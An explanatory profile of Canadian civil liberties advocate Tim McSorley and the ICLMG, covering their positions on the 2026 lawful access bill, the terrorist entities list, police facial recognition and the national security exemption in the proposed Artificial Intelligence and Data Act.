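# Tim McSorley of the International Civil Liberties Monitoring Group and his views on surveillance and AI law

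## McSorley's career and the coalition he coordinates

Tim McSorley has been the national coordinator of the International Civil Liberties Monitoring Group (ICLMG) since November 2016. The ICLMG is a coalition of 45 Canadian organisations that tracks how anti-terrorism and national security laws affect civil liberties. A good part of his job is telling members of Parliament and senators what the coalition thinks is wrong with bills on policing, intelligence and surveillance. This work came to include artificial intelligence, and he testified on facial recognition in 2022 and on the federal government's proposed AI law in 2023. When he testifies, he can speak for unions, faith groups, aid agencies and human rights organisations in a coalition that has followed national security law for more than twenty years.

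McSorley studied journalism and political science at Concordia University in Montreal. According to ICLMG's *Staff* page, he then coordinated the Media Co-op, an independent media network, and *The Dominion*, a magazine. He later coordinated the Voices-Voix Coalition, which defended the right to dissent and free expression in Canada. When ICLMG hired him, its co-chair Dominique Peschard cited his experience running a coalition and his knowledge of national security policy (*Appointment of our new National Coordinator, Tim McSorley*). He tends to base his arguments about a technology on the record of the agencies that use it.

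He still writes commentary, and in two of the 2022 pieces on ICLMG's *Editorials & commentary* page he accused the federal police of breaking national security disclosure rules and demanded answers about Canada's role in the case of Shamima Begum, who left Britain as a schoolgirl to join Islamic State. He is also a senior fellow at the Centre for Free Expression in Toronto, whose *Tim McSorley* profile lists new forms of surveillance, religious and racial profiling, and the use of secret evidence among his current priorities.

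### The coalition

ICLMG grew out of Canada's response to the attacks of 11 September 2001. Parliament adopted the country's first Anti-terrorism Act on 18 December of that year. ICLMG's *25 years after the Anti-terrorism Act* (2026), which announces an anniversary conference, says the Act was adopted just two months after it was introduced, with minimal debate. In Inter Pares' *Defending civil liberties, defending democracy* (2025), McSorley said aid organisations worried that the new laws could restrict humanitarian work and cooperation with partners abroad. Inter Pares, itself an aid organisation, helped call the first meetings, and the coalition formed in 2002.

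The coalition had about 43 members when McSorley arrived and has 45 now. They include labour, environmental, legal, faith, immigrant and refugee groups, and the Canadian Association of University Teachers (CAUT). When MPs questioned McSorley in October 2025, he told them that the coalition takes no position on its members' own activities (openparliament.ca, 2025).

ICLMG (2026) says that it accepts no money from political parties or any level of government, and it asks readers for donations starting at a dollar a month. Its staff page lists only two people, McSorley and Xan Dagenais, who handles communications and research. ICLMG's documents don't all represent McSorley speaking for himself, since the coalition signs its briefs as a coalition. He also sometimes testifies for someone else.

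### The agencies, their reviewer and the committees

McSorley's work often deals with four federal agencies. The Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) is the federal police force, the Canadian Security Intelligence Service (CSIS) gathers intelligence on threats to the country, the Communications Security Establishment (CSE) handles signals intelligence and cyber operations, and the Canada Border Services Agency (CBSA) controls the border. The independent National Security and Intelligence Review Agency (NSIRA) reviews what these agencies do, but mostly after the fact, which is why McSorley and ICLMG so often ask who has to approve a power before anyone uses it.

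They make most of their requests to parliamentary committees. After the House of Commons approves a bill in principle, a committee of MPs hears witnesses, then goes through the bill clause by clause and votes on amendments. The Senate repeats the process. Anyone may send the committee a written submission, called a brief, but witnesses need an invitation to appear. Each witness gets about five minutes for an opening statement, and then MPs take turns asking questions.

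A brief can easily reach committee members too late to influence amendments. On 2 June 2026 the digital rights group OpenMedia told the House public safety committee that it had submitted a brief on 15 May, but members still did not have it. The clerk explained that it was waiting for translation. The deadline for amendments had passed the day before. The chair, Jean-Yves Duclos, said the committee had to stop taking evidence at some point or the process would never end (Standing Committee on Public Safety and National Security, *Evidence*, 2026).

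### Powers that outlast the emergency

In the Inter Pares interview, McSorley argued that governments pass national security laws in a crisis and that the laws then "tend to stick around and get repurposed". He said authorities had used them against Indigenous land defenders and were now using them against people protesting over Gaza. He also said that people who see others face serious charges for putting up posters or for graffiti think twice about speaking, even if prosecutors later drop the charges. He accepted that hate, violence and intimidation need a response, but said the powers to deal with them already exist.

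The interview offers little evidence, because McSorley named three statutes but no case in which police or prosecutors used one against a protester. ICLMG later pointed to CBC News reporting from March 2026 on how the RCMP spied on Indigenous organisations. That reporting supports his claim that security agencies watch political movements. But police can do that without any anti-terrorism law, so it does not show that a power created for one purpose was later used for another.

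The government's case for its 2026 lawful access bill starts with stalled investigations. ("Lawful access" is the Canadian term for police and intelligence access to communications and data under legal authority.) Ministers, backed by police and intelligence agencies, say the law must catch up with increasingly sophisticated criminal use of technology (CP24, 2026). In May 2026, the Standing Committee on Public Safety and National Security (2026) heard that delay can mean serious and continuing harm to victims, and that half of the bill would only make sure companies are technically able to answer requests that existing law already permits. In June, the public safety minister, Gary Anandasangaree, told MPs more bluntly to "choose" victims by speeding the bill through (Global News, *Minister says MPs must 'choose' victims by fast-tracking lawful access bill*, 2026).

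So the two sides disagree about values and about the factual question of whether investigators lack tools they need. Two bills, one from the start of McSorley's tenure and one still before Parliament, show how he and the coalition argue the point.

### Bill C-59

Bill C-59, the National Security Act, 2017, was the government's revision of Bill C-51, a much disputed anti-terrorism law from 2015. In CAUT's *Interview / Tim McSorley*, McSorley objected that the bill gave security agencies more powers with too little oversight. He said that surveillance would reach people's personal information and would most affect communities that some already unjustly regarded as a threat. He also criticized the bill for omitting, for example, protection for travellers at the border, where he said the rules on searching phones and using what officers find were a "huge legal grey area".

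Parliament passed C-59 in June 2019. It created NSIRA and gave CSIS new authority to collect datasets and CSE new authority for cyber operations. ICLMG was still objecting to both of those powers in 2026, but it appears to see value in NSIRA. By 2026 the coalition was calling it "baffling" that the government had not given the agency a larger role in the new lawful access regime. That position is consistent with McSorley's criticism in the CAUT interview that C-59 had too little oversight for the powers it granted.

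In the CAUT interview, McSorley dismissed the government's external review of Canadian professor Hassan Diab's extradition to France because the reviewer would work in private, might not see every document, and had no mandate to recommend changes to the Extradition Act.

### Bill C-22 of 2026

Canadian bill numbers restart with each session. An unrelated Bill C-22, from 2016, created a committee of parliamentarians that oversees national security matters. The 2026 Bill C-22 is the Lawful Access Act, which has two parts.

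Part 1 changes how police and CSIS obtain information about a company's customers. Without a warrant, an officer could ask a telecommunications provider whether it has an account linked to a given name, email address or phone number, and the provider would have to answer yes or no. To learn more, police would need a court order for "subscriber information", which covers names, addresses, the services a person uses, and the dates and devices involved. They could get the order on "reasonable grounds to suspect", a lower standard than the "reasonable grounds to believe" that ICLMG says applies today.

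Part 2 would create a separate law, the Supporting Authorized Access to Information Act, which would let the government require "electronic service providers" to build and maintain the technical means to give investigators access. As introduced, it would also have let the government make them keep metadata (records of who contacted whom, when and from where, but not the content) for up to a year. Cabinet would set public rules for classes of "core" providers, and the minister could issue secret orders to any provider with the approval of the Intelligence Commissioner, a retired judge. A provider could refuse to create a "systemic vulnerability", meaning a weakness that carries a substantial risk of unauthorized access to information.

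In its brief of 24 May, *Bill C-22, An Act respecting lawful access* (2026), ICLMG asked MPs to reject the bill, or at least to amend Part 1 significantly and withdraw Part 2 entirely. It gave the government some credit because an abandoned predecessor, Bill C-2, would have allowed much broader demands for information without a warrant. But it found Part 2 almost unchanged, with metadata retention added.

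The coalition first objects to the scope of Part 2, whose definition of a provider is wide enough to include a local bookshop or a dating site. A minister might never serve an order on a bookshop, but a provider under a secret order could not reveal that it had received one, so the public could not check. The coalition's technical argument, that an access point built for police is also available to anyone else who finds it, is stronger. ICLMG cited the Salt Typhoon attack of 2023–24, in which hackers exploited the access points that American telecommunications companies maintain for government interception. It also doubted that anyone can measure the "substantial risk" on which the bill's safeguard depends.

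To argue that the new powers weren't needed, ICLMG relied partly on a 2025 report by the National Security and Intelligence Committee of Parliamentarians, which the older C-22 created. According to the coalition, the committee found that the agencies lacked evidence for the new powers and had been largely effective without them. ICLMG also conceded that the committee was fairly supportive of new lawful access legislation, so both sides can use the report.

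The Canadian Bar Association told the House committee much the same about evidence, and noted that courts can already order companies to assist. It wanted ministerial orders removed and encryption expressly protected, a narrower remedy than removing all of Part 2, as ICLMG wanted.

ICLMG asked to appear and says it got no answer. McSorley testified on 2 June 2026 on behalf of the Centre for Free Expression. His statement, which ICLMG (2026) published, took a different approach from the coalition's brief. He argued that people need privacy while they read, think and talk with those close to them, before their ideas are ready for the public, and that surveillance at that stage damages democratic debate. He drew on two Supreme Court of Canada decisions, *R. v. Spencer* (2014), which treats anonymity as a part of privacy, and *R. v. Marakah* (2017), which extends the expectation of privacy to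 electronic conversations. He also warned that Canada could end up helping foreign investigations into conduct that is legal in Canada. He overstated one point when he said the bill would require all providers to retain data for up to a year, since the coalition's own brief describes a power to order retention.

At the same hearing, the encrypted messaging service Signal said it would leave Canada before it betrayed its users. Anandasangaree had said that the bill was never meant to breach encryption and that amendments would make this clear, according to Narcity's *MPs get an earful from opponents of 'lawful access' bill*. Late on 17 June, the government cut off committee debate. ICLMG and its allies complained in *Privacy experts and civil liberties groups denounce the Liberal government's shut down* (2026) that more than 100 amendments were pending and only a fraction of them had been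 discussed. The House passed the bill the next day. Last-minute changes left a maximum retention period of six months, according to the Canadian Civil Liberties Association's campaign page *Stop Bill C-22*.

In November ICLMG made the same requests to the Senate and also asked for annual public reports on the warrantless yes-or-no demands. In *Doubling Down on Metadata*, Michael Geist (2026), a law professor who opposes much of the bill, reported that the Senate committee adopted 11 of 19 amendments. Three passed despite the sponsor's objections. One would require every obligation on a provider to be necessary and proportionate, another tightened the definition of systemic vulnerability, and the third created an annual report on subscriber information orders. That report is close to what ICLMG wanted but covers a different power.

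The committee did not change the metadata retention provisions. Officials had told senators that limiting retention to data companies already collect "would undermine one of the key goals of the legislation". That admission supports the coalition's case, because it means Part 2 would create new records about people who are not suspected of anything, as well as help companies answer requests for data they already have.

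The full Senate passed the bill on 3 December 2026 by 58 votes to 6, with three abstentions, after rejecting a last amendment to protect encryption (Geist, 2026, *I Obviously Believe It Can*). The bill now goes back to the House, which must decide what to do with the Senate's changes. The government opposes the "necessary and proportionate" requirement. ICLMG has therefore lost on its main demand in both chambers. The bill is somewhat narrower than the one ICLMG first opposed, but so many companies, lawyers and civil society groups pushed for changes that nobody can say how much of the narrowing is due to ICLMG.

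### The terrorist entities list

Besides his testimony in 2022, 2023 and June 2026, McSorley appeared before the House justice committee on 30 October 2025, where MPs asked him about the terrorist entities list. Cabinet can put a group on this list if it is satisfied that there are reasonable grounds to believe the group knowingly carried out, attempted, took part in or facilitated terrorist activity, under the Government of Canada's *Regulations Establishing a List of Entities* (2002). Listing freezes the group's assets and makes it a crime to support it financially or in kind. The coalition objects to the listing procedure, but McSorley told the committee that it had not examined every organisation on the list, according to openparliament.ca (2025).

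That dispute resumed on 23 November 2026, when the government added Masar Badil, a Palestinian movement, as an alias of Samidoun, a Palestinian prisoner solidarity network already on the terrorist entities list. Four days later, in *Canadian civil liberties coalition reiterates call for end to terrorist entities listing* (2026), ICLMG repeated its call to abolish the listing regime. It objected that the government can rely on secret, untested intelligence, which the listed group must then challenge without seeing most of it. The threshold for adding an alias is even lower, since the minister needs only reasonable grounds to believe that a listed group is using the name. ICLMG also questioned the timing, because Masar Badil was about to hold a conference that others wanted stopped.

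Canada's list of terrorist entities supports McSorley's argument about how powers spread better than anything in his interview. Canada created the list after September 2001, and Public Safety Canada's *Currently listed entities* now includes Tren de Aragua and the Bishnoi Gang, both known mainly for organised crime, alongside the Taliban and Palestinian Islamic Jihad. The case for abolishing the list is harder to make, because Parliament could keep it and give listed groups a proper hearing, with an independent lawyer to test the secret evidence. ICLMG has wanted the list abolished since 2002, and says the government has never shown that it works well enough to justify its use.

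## Whether police and intelligence agencies should use facial recognition

McSorley objects that police can use facial recognition to search for someone's face in a database without that person ever finding out. This is similar to one of ICLMG's objections to the terrorist entities list, that a listed group cannot see most of the intelligence against it.

McSorley and ICLMG want Canada to ban federal police and intelligence agencies from using facial recognition for surveillance, and they say more accurate software would not change their position. A phone uses facial recognition to check its owner's face against one stored record, but police usually use it to identify a stranger by comparing one picture with a database of many people. Software can also run that comparison live on everyone who passes a camera.

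### Clearview AI and the call for a ban

ICLMG was already campaigning against mass surveillance, by camera and online, when the RCMP admitted in late February 2020 that it had been using software from the American company Clearview AI for months. The force had previously denied using it. Clearview had copied about three billion images from the internet without asking the people in them. An officer could upload a photograph of an unknown person, and the software would search those images for the same face.

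That July, McSorley and Laura Tribe, the executive director of OpenMedia, led a campaign for a federal ban, as Global News reported. Their open letter to Bill Blair, then the public safety minister, had the support of 31 organisations and 46 individuals. According to ICLMG's *Canadian Government Must Ban Use of Facial Recognition by Federal Law Enforcement*, the signatories also wanted a public consultation and changes to the Privacy Act, which covers federal institutions, and the Personal Information Protection and Electronic Documents Act (PIPEDA), which covers companies. McSorley later said the letter led to a conversation with Blair's director of policy that was "more of a listening session". He learned that the border agency was not then using live facial recognition, but he learned nothing about CSIS.

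The Privacy Commissioner and three provincial counterparts reported in February 2021 that Clearview had broken PIPEDA by collecting images on a massive scale without consent and for inappropriate purposes. PIPEDA lets companies use some "publicly available" information without consent, but only the kinds listed in its regulations, and the exception did not cover Clearview. *Privacy Commissioner of Canada's Guidelines for Use of Facial Recognition Technology*, a summary by the law firm AHBL, says the commissioners found that Clearview's purpose amounted to mass identification and surveillance by a private company. Clearview had left the Canadian market in July 2020. It challenged the commissioners in court, arguing among other things that freedom of expression gave it a right to collect data from the internet.

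*Police use of Facial Recognition Technology in Canada and the Way Forward* (June 2021), a special report to Parliament by the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada, concluded that the RCMP had broken the Privacy Act by collecting personal information from a company that had gathered it illegally. The RCMP replied that the Act does not explicitly require it to check whether a supplier obeys the law. Daniel Therrien, then the Privacy Commissioner, accepted that the duty wasn't explicit but said the Act must imply it, because otherwise an agency could pay a company to do what it may not do itself. He still wanted Parliament to write the duty into the Act, which suggests that the RCMP had a point about the wording.

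ICLMG also tried to influence the Commissioner's advice to public bodies. On 20 October 2021, it submitted *Consultation on draft privacy guidance on facial recognition for police agencies*. In October 2023, the Commissioner opened another consultation, this one on biometrics (body measurements such as faces, fingerprints and voices), and ICLMG commented in writing and in a call with the Commissioner's staff.

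### McSorley's testimony in 2022

On 24 March 2022, McSorley appeared before the House of Commons Standing Committee on Access to Information, Privacy and Ethics (ETHI). He began his opening statement, published in openparliament.ca's *Evidence of meeting #12 for Access to Information, Privacy and Ethics*, by discussing bias. He said some of the most widely used facial recognition algorithms make more mistakes with women and people of colour, whom police and intelligence agencies already watch more closely. In national security work, he said, a mistake could link an innocent person to terrorism, and even an allegation of that kind can follow someone for life.

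He then argued that facial recognition would allow mass surveillance without a warrant even if it were unbiased. Police need a judge's authorization to surveil an individual, but he said the law leaves unclear whether they need it to identify people by their faces. They could therefore scan everyone in a public square or at a protest to find one person. His last concern was that agencies adopt the technology in secret and under a patchwork of privacy rules. He noted that the RCMP had used some form of facial recognition for 20 years without public debate.

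McSorley asked for an immediate ban on facial recognition surveillance and a consultation on how to regulate the technology in general. He also wanted the government to reform privacy law for companies and public bodies, and to give the Privacy Commissioner stronger enforcement powers.

According to the ethics committee's transcript, McSorley told MP Ryan Williams that a consultation should decide which uses of facial recognition to ban as "no-go zones", and that these would have to include mass surveillance of public places. He said independent reviewers should check the remaining tools for accuracy, bias and effects on human rights before police adopt them, and a government agency should keep a directory of the tools federal agencies use. Federal agencies are already supposed to assess the privacy impact of new projects, he said, but they often skip the assessment or keep it secret. The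 National Security and Intelligence Review Agency was reviewing how security agencies used biometrics, but he thought it could take a couple of years to publish anything.

Matthew Green asked how to stop agencies from using companies to get around the law. McSorley wanted strict rules on contracts between agencies and companies, "if not bans", and said the issue needed more study.

Apart from Clearview, McSorley's main example was IntelCenter, an American company that sells police a "terrorist facial recognition" service. The company claims to have collected more than 700,000 images of people associated with terrorism from online sources. McSorley objected that nobody oversees how it decides who belongs in the database. ICLMG's *Brief presented to the House of Commons Standing Committee* (13 April 2022) cited an investigation by the news site The Tyee into the RCMP's $20,000 contract with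 the company. RCMP policy required officers to report any software purchase over $500 and get it approved, but they did not do so and gave the purchase labels such as "photography services".

McSorley told MPs that police use the IntelCenter database "to essentially identify those people as terrorists", but he offered no case in which the RCMP did so. Gordon Sage, who headed the RCMP's Sensitive and Specialized Investigative Services, told the committee that the force had acquired IntelCenter only for an internal trial and never used it in an investigation. He said the division involved stopped using it in March 2018, after the force learned that it wasn't approved for operational use. The purchase better supports McSorley's complaint about oversight, because officers acquired a very sensitive tool without the required approval.

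He also told MPs that CSIS would not say whether it used facial recognition, and that the agency claimed it had no obligation to tell the public. ICLMG accepted that intelligence agencies might have to keep the details of current operations secret, but saw no reason they could not debate the technology in public. The secrecy also limits McSorley's case, since he cannot show that CSIS uses facial recognition.

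A later clarification from the RCMP supported McSorley's argument about transparency. Sage testified that Clearview's was the only facial recognition technology the force had used. In July 2022 the RCMP wrote to the committee to clarify that it also used Spotlight and Traffic Jam, which search websites for missing people and victims of trafficking or sexual exploitation. Both tools use facial recognition, and neither had gone through the approval program the RCMP set up after the Clearview affair.

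### Whether better accuracy would answer him

Alex LaPlante, who worked at the Royal Bank of Canada's AI lab but spoke for herself, testified alongside McSorley. She said the best systems could reach 99.9% accuracy and perform consistently across demographic groups, but that with other systems, false positives (incorrect matches) could be 10 to 100 times more common for racialized people and women.

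ICLMG's brief gives the same range, but attributes it to the US National Institute of Standards and Technology and applies it to facial recognition technology in general. LaPlante's wording was more careful, because the gap depends heavily on the algorithm. The technology was also improving fast. Nestor Maslej of Stanford University told the committee that some of the top algorithms of 2017 had error rates of roughly 20% to 50% on certain tests. By 2021, none had an error rate above 3%, and the best had a rate of 0.1%. These figures date from 2022 or earlier, so the best systems are probably more accurate now.

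Even a small error rate can produce many misidentifications in a large crowd. Rob Jenkins, a psychology professor at the University of York, gave the example of Heathrow Airport, which has about 100,000 passengers a day. He said 99% accuracy would mean 100 misidentifications a day, but the correct number is 1,000.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that an airport scans 100,000 travellers a day for 10 wanted people, and that the system wrongly flags one traveller in 1,000. That produces about 100 false alerts a day. Even if the system catches all 10 wanted people, roughly 10 out of every 11 alerts are wrong. Now suppose that a tenth of the travellers belong to a group with a false alert rate ten times higher. Those 10,000 people would get about 100 false alerts, more than half the total, while the other 90,000 would get about 90.

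Better software would help a lot. If it wrongly flagged only one traveller in a million, the airport would get about one false alert every ten days. But Jenkins warned that vendors often report results from ideal conditions, while police have to work with bad lighting, odd angles and distant cameras. The RCMP and the Toronto police both say that a person always checks the software's results. This safeguard helps, but Jenkins said that even experienced passport officers make mistakes about 10% of the time when they compare faces.

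McSorley's argument about mass surveillance applies even to a system that never makes a mistake, because it would still have scanned 100,000 people to find 10. According to ICLMG, Canada's border agency ran live facial recognition at Toronto's Pearson Airport for six months in 2016 and compared nearly 3 million travellers with 5,000 stored images. The only public warning was a vague notice on the agency's website.

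Brenda McPhail, then at the Canadian Civil Liberties Association (CCLA), told the committee that accurate systems might be more dangerous than inaccurate ones. Police already direct more surveillance at some racial groups, so a tool that identifies members of those groups perfectly could make discrimination more precise. McSorley agreed with her. Their argument is a good reason to worry about who police choose to search for, but it would also apply to fingerprints, which most people would not ban. Faces differ from fingerprints because a camera can capture them from a distance, without the person's knowledge or cooperation.

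Accuracy matters much more when police search for one suspect in a serious crime, because the main danger then is arresting the wrong person. Witnesses named three Black men in the United States whom police had wrongly arrested after relying on facial recognition. McPhail knew of no such case in Canada, and she thought this was partly because Canadian police had been cautious.

### Ban, moratorium or regulation

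McPhail wanted to ban facial recognition for mass surveillance and suspend targeted police use until Parliament passed a law with independent oversight and real enforcement. In the CCLA's response to the 2021 consultation on police guidance, McPhail (2021) argued that no legal or technical framework could make mass surveillance with this technology safe. She thought a moratorium on all other uses would give Parliament time to decide which are worth having. She told MPs that people on both sides of the debate had valid points.

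ICLMG's position is very close to hers. Its brief supports a ban on some forms of facial recognition surveillance and a moratorium on other uses by federal agencies, although McSorley mentioned only the ban in his opening statement. Deciding what counts as surveillance is harder. ICLMG includes systems that search images after the event, while Sage did not think that searching Clearview's three billion images was mass surveillance. McSorley acknowledged to MPs that people disagree about the term.

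Toronto police practice shows why the definition matters. Colin Stairs, the force's chief information officer, said that officers take a still from a camera near a crime scene and compare it with the force's mugshots. He likened this to witness testimony and said that police treat a match only as a lead they must confirm in other ways. ICLMG objects that mugshot databases include people who were acquitted or had their charges dropped. It is still unclear whether ICLMG wants this kind of search banned or only suspended.

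LaPlante saw a lot of value in the technology and wanted to regulate it according to risk. Developers and users would have to assess a system's impact before using it, get consent for collecting biometric data and use that data only for the stated purpose. Because a system's performance can change as the data changes, they would also have to keep testing it and withdraw it if it stopped working as intended. She said banks already manage risky AI systems in similar ways. These rules are a good answer to bad software, but consent is hard to apply to policing, since a suspect will rarely agree to a search.

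Therrien opposed a complete moratorium. He thought police should be able to use facial recognition for compelling purposes, such as investigating serious crimes or finding missing children. Under his proposal, a law would list the permitted purposes and prohibit all others. Police would also have to show that each use was necessary and proportionate, and an independent body could audit them and issue orders.

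Sage cited an RCMP case in support of this view, saying that facial recognition had helped identify and find a sexually exploited child after traditional methods had failed for nine or ten years. He told the committee that the RCMP used Clearview in only three investigations, two to identify victims and one to track a fugitive abroad, and that none led to a prosecution in Canada. The Commissioner had found that only 6% of the RCMP's Clearview searches appeared to involve identifying victims, and that the force could not account for about 85%. Sage said these were tests in which officers searched for themselves or for celebrities.

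The child's case is a strong argument against banning every use, but it doesn't excuse a force that let officers obtain licences without any legal review. It also complicates Therrien's position, because a child with no arrest record won't appear in a mugshot database. A search like this may need a huge collection of ordinary people's photographs, which is what Clearview had gathered illegally. A law that allows police to search for missing children would have to specify where the images can come from. McSorley did not say in his recommendations whether his ban would cover such a search. Therrien's approach could at least permit it while prohibiting mass surveillance.

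### What the committee and the government did

In October 2022, the ETHI Committee published *Facial Recognition Technology and the Growing Power of Artificial Intelligence* after hearing 33 witnesses. Members of all four parties on the committee supported the report's 19 recommendations, according to Law360 Canada.

The report summarised McSorley's three concerns and quoted him on the RCMP's collection of information about people online. It gave his account of IntelCenter and the RCMP's reply without endorsing either, but it criticised RCMP officials for being very reluctant to give complete answers.

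The ETHI Committee recommended much of what McSorley wanted. It called on the government to prohibit mass surveillance, create a public registry of AI tools and strengthen the Privacy Commissioner's ability to impose penalties. It also called for the law to require federal institutions to ensure that their suppliers collect personal information lawfully, and to ban the capture of Canadians' images from the internet or public spaces for facial recognition databases.

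But the committee's main recommendation on police use was weaker than a ban. It called for a moratorium on facial recognition by federal police and Canadian industries "unless implemented in confirmed consultation" with the Privacy Commissioner's office or with a judge's authorization. Read literally, this would let the RCMP consult the Commissioner, hear objections and go ahead anyway. The committee also made several of its transparency recommendations "subject to national security concerns", although ICLMG had asked for an end to the exceptions that let police and national security agencies avoid disclosing what they do.

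The Government of Canada "acknowledged" the call for a moratorium without agreeing to it. It said that the Privacy Act already covered federal agencies' use of facial recognition and that the Justice Department was reviewing the Act. For companies, it pointed to Bill C-27, which included AIDA, its proposed AI law. It argued that laws that don't single out a technology stay relevant as technology changes. But Therrien had already told the committee that general principles leave police a lot of discretion, so a technology this risky needs specific prohibitions.

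In June 2023 McSorley and ICLMG joined other experts and organisations in calling the response inadequate. Their *Joint Letter of Concern regarding the government's response to the ETHI Report*, published by the Women's Legal Education and Action Fund (LEAF), pointed out that the government was relying on a directive on automated decisions that exempts national security systems. The letter also wrongly said that the European Union had banned police facial recognition in public spaces in 2021. ICLMG's brief had correctly described a European Parliament vote, with legislation still to come.

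Bill C-27 never became law, so the changes the government had promised through it never took effect. In 2022, in the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Privacy guidance on facial recognition for police agencies*, privacy commissioners told police to confirm their legal authority and assess privacy risks before using the technology. They also said that existing law was insufficient and left significant uncertainty about when police could use it lawfully. In early 2024, Ontario's commissioner issued guidance on mugshot searches and said it was still unclear whether these programs were lawful, according to Biometric Update's *Ontario privacy commissioner addresses police facial recognition mugshot programs*.

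*Privacy Commissioner Of Canada Publishes Guidance On Biometrics* (Hung, 2025) reported that the federal Commissioner released new guidance on biometrics on 11 August 2025. The guidance followed the consultation in which ICLMG had taken part. It can help a careful police force follow the law, but it cannot impose the ban McSorley asked for or the moratorium the committee recommended.

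## The national security exemption in Canada's proposed AI law

When MPs asked the government to restrict facial recognition, it pointed to Bill C-27, which contained the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (AIDA). AIDA would have made companies check their AI systems for bias and other risks, but it would not have applied to systems under the direction or control of the defence minister or the heads of CSIS and CSE. In November 2023 McSorley told MPs it was "inconceivable" that anyone could justify such a broad exemption. He wanted them to delete it, although he would have preferred all of AIDA withdrawn.

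### What AIDA would have required

The government introduced AIDA in June 2022 as part of Bill C-27. The act put most of its duties on whoever designed, developed, supplied or ran an AI system in the course of international or interprovincial trade. They had to determine whether the system was "high-impact" and, if it was, identify and reduce the risks of harm and "biased output", monitor whether their measures worked, keep records and publish a plain-language description of the system. Harm meant physical or psychological injury, property damage or economic loss to an individual. Biased output meant a result that treated someone worse, without justification, on a ground prohibited by Canadian human rights law.

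The bill left the definition of "high-impact" to later regulations, so MPs could not tell which systems they were voting to regulate. On 28 November 2023 the industry minister, François-Philippe Champagne, sent the House industry committee amendments that listed seven classes of high-impact use. The classes included hiring, deciding who gets a service, identifying people by their faces or other biometric information without their consent, and helping police officers do their jobs, according to his department's attached guide (Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada, 2023).

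The amendments also divided the duties by role. A company putting a high-impact system on the market would have to assess the effects of its intended and foreseeable uses, test its safeguards, build in features for human oversight and write a manual. Whoever ran the system would have to supervise it and collect feedback from users. If it caused serious harm, they would have to report the incident to a new AI and Data Commissioner and stop using the system until they had fixed it.

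### What subsection 3(2) excluded

AIDA had two exclusions. Subsection 3(1) excluded government institutions as defined in the Privacy Act, so the RCMP, CSIS and other federal agencies would have had no duties under AIDA. Subsection 3(2) exempted private companies when they worked on "a product, service or activity" under the direction or control of certain officials.

The exemption named the Minister of National Defence, the Director of CSIS and the Chief of CSE. Paragraph (d) added anyone else in charge of a federal or provincial department or agency whom Cabinet named by regulation. The heads of the RCMP and the border agency were not on the list, but Cabinet could have added them without going back to Parliament. Paragraph (d) did not require the department or agency to do security work, so Cabinet could have added the head of a provincial health ministry.

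McSorley called this an "open-ended list of national security agencies", which if anything understates how far paragraph (d) could reach. ICLMG's written brief said that any private system under the direction or control of "the government" would escape regulation. This overstated the exemption's immediate effect, because the claim would have been true only if Cabinet had added many names to the list.

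The exemption depended on who controlled a system, whatever its purpose. If CSIS had hired a company to build software that ranks job applicants, AIDA would not have applied, even though hiring was the first category on the minister's list and such software doesn't have to involve operational secrets.

The minister's amendments did not change any of this. *Proposed Amendments to Part 3 of Bill C-27* (Austin, Akinremi and Di Felice, 2023), a law firm's combined version of the act and the amendments, shows section 3 unchanged.

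### One face-matching tool and three buyers

Suppose a company makes software that compares faces on camera with stored photographs, and sells it to a national chain of shops that wants to spot known shoplifters. Under the minister's amendments the software would be high-impact, because it identifies people from biometric information without their consent. The company would have to assess the risk that it misidentifies, say, Black customers more often than white ones, then reduce that risk and test whether the fix worked. The chain would have to supervise the system and report serious harm. (A single corner shop might have escaped its share of the duties, because AIDA covered only systems used in international or interprovincial trade.)

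Now suppose CSIS hires the same company to build a version to its own specifications. The product is under the direction of CSIS's Director, so subsection 3(2) exempts the company from all of these duties, and subsection 3(1) already excludes CSIS. The software might make the same mistakes as the version in the shops, but the consequences of a mistake could be far worse than being questioned by a security guard.

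If the RCMP bought the commercial version ready-made, the company would keep its duties under AIDA, because the RCMP's commissioner was not on the list in subsection 3(2). The department's guide confirms that AIDA would apply to high-impact systems sold for use by police, but the RCMP itself would have no duties under it. According to openparliament.ca's *Evidence of meeting #94 for Industry, Science and Technology*, Sam Andrey of The Dais, a think tank at Toronto Metropolitan University, called this a "double standard" because the developer would have to follow rules that the public servants using the tool would not.

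If Cabinet had added the RCMP's commissioner to the list, the company might have been exempt from its duties too, but this is uncertain because AIDA did not define "direction or control". An agency that writes the specifications for a tool is directing its development, while one that licenses a finished product arguably controls only its own copy, and the company should have done its assessments before putting the product on the market. It is less clear whether the exemption would have applied if CSIS asked for changes to a commercial product, or if the company ran the software on its own servers and CSIS only sent it pictures. Companies would have had a reason to read the words broadly, and the bill gave a regulator little basis for rejecting that reading.

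### McSorley's case against the exemption

ICLMG sent the committee its *Brief on Bill C-27* (2023) on 22 September, with ten recommendations. The group asked MPs to remove AIDA from the bill, consult the public and bring back stronger legislation. If MPs kept AIDA, the group asked them to delete subsection 3(2). McSorley made both requests in person on 2 November.

In his opening statement, which openparliament.ca published, he said that Canada's security agencies had been open about their interest in AI for facial recognition, surveillance, border security and data analysis, but that no clear framework regulated these tools. AIDA could have filled part of the gap by regulating the companies that make the tools. Instead, he said, it would let companies build tools for the agencies without assessing them for harm or bias, which would create "a human rights and civil liberties black hole".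 He also asked what would happen if someone leaked or stole such a tool, or sold it outside Canada's jurisdiction.

ICLMG expected the government to reply that AIDA would apply once a company sold the tool commercially. The coalition argued that this ignores how an agency uses the tool before then. Rules on a later commercial version do not help someone whom faulty software flags as a security risk. ICLMG also warned that companies might sell the tool in countries with weak AI laws, or press Canada to relax its rules so that they could repackage a security product for the private market.

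The point about harm during agency use is convincing, but the point about leaks and theft is much weaker. AIDA's main duties concerned harm and bias, and a company could fulfil them and still lose its code to a hacker. A face-matching tool that works equally well on everyone could still be used for surveillance if stolen. AIDA also covered international trade, so it might well have applied to a company that resold a tool abroad once CSIS no longer directed or controlled it.

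The brief also relied on a March 2023 report to the UN Human Rights Council by Fionnuala Ní Aoláin, then Special Rapporteur on counter-terrorism and human rights. She was "deeply concerned with the entrenched practice" of exempting military and national security AI from ordinary oversight. In her view, governments were invoking security to bring in high-risk technologies through the "back door". She wanted the European Union's AI Act to cover systems developed for military or dual use, and a planned Council of Europe convention to cover AI for national defence.

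Her report supports ICLMG on the principle, but it is not evidence that any Canadian tool caused harm. She also concedes, with the word "entrenched", that many countries have similar exemptions. The EU did not fully follow her advice, and its AI Act, adopted in 2024, excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. That exclusion is still narrower than subsection 3(2), which would have exempted CSIS's hiring software.

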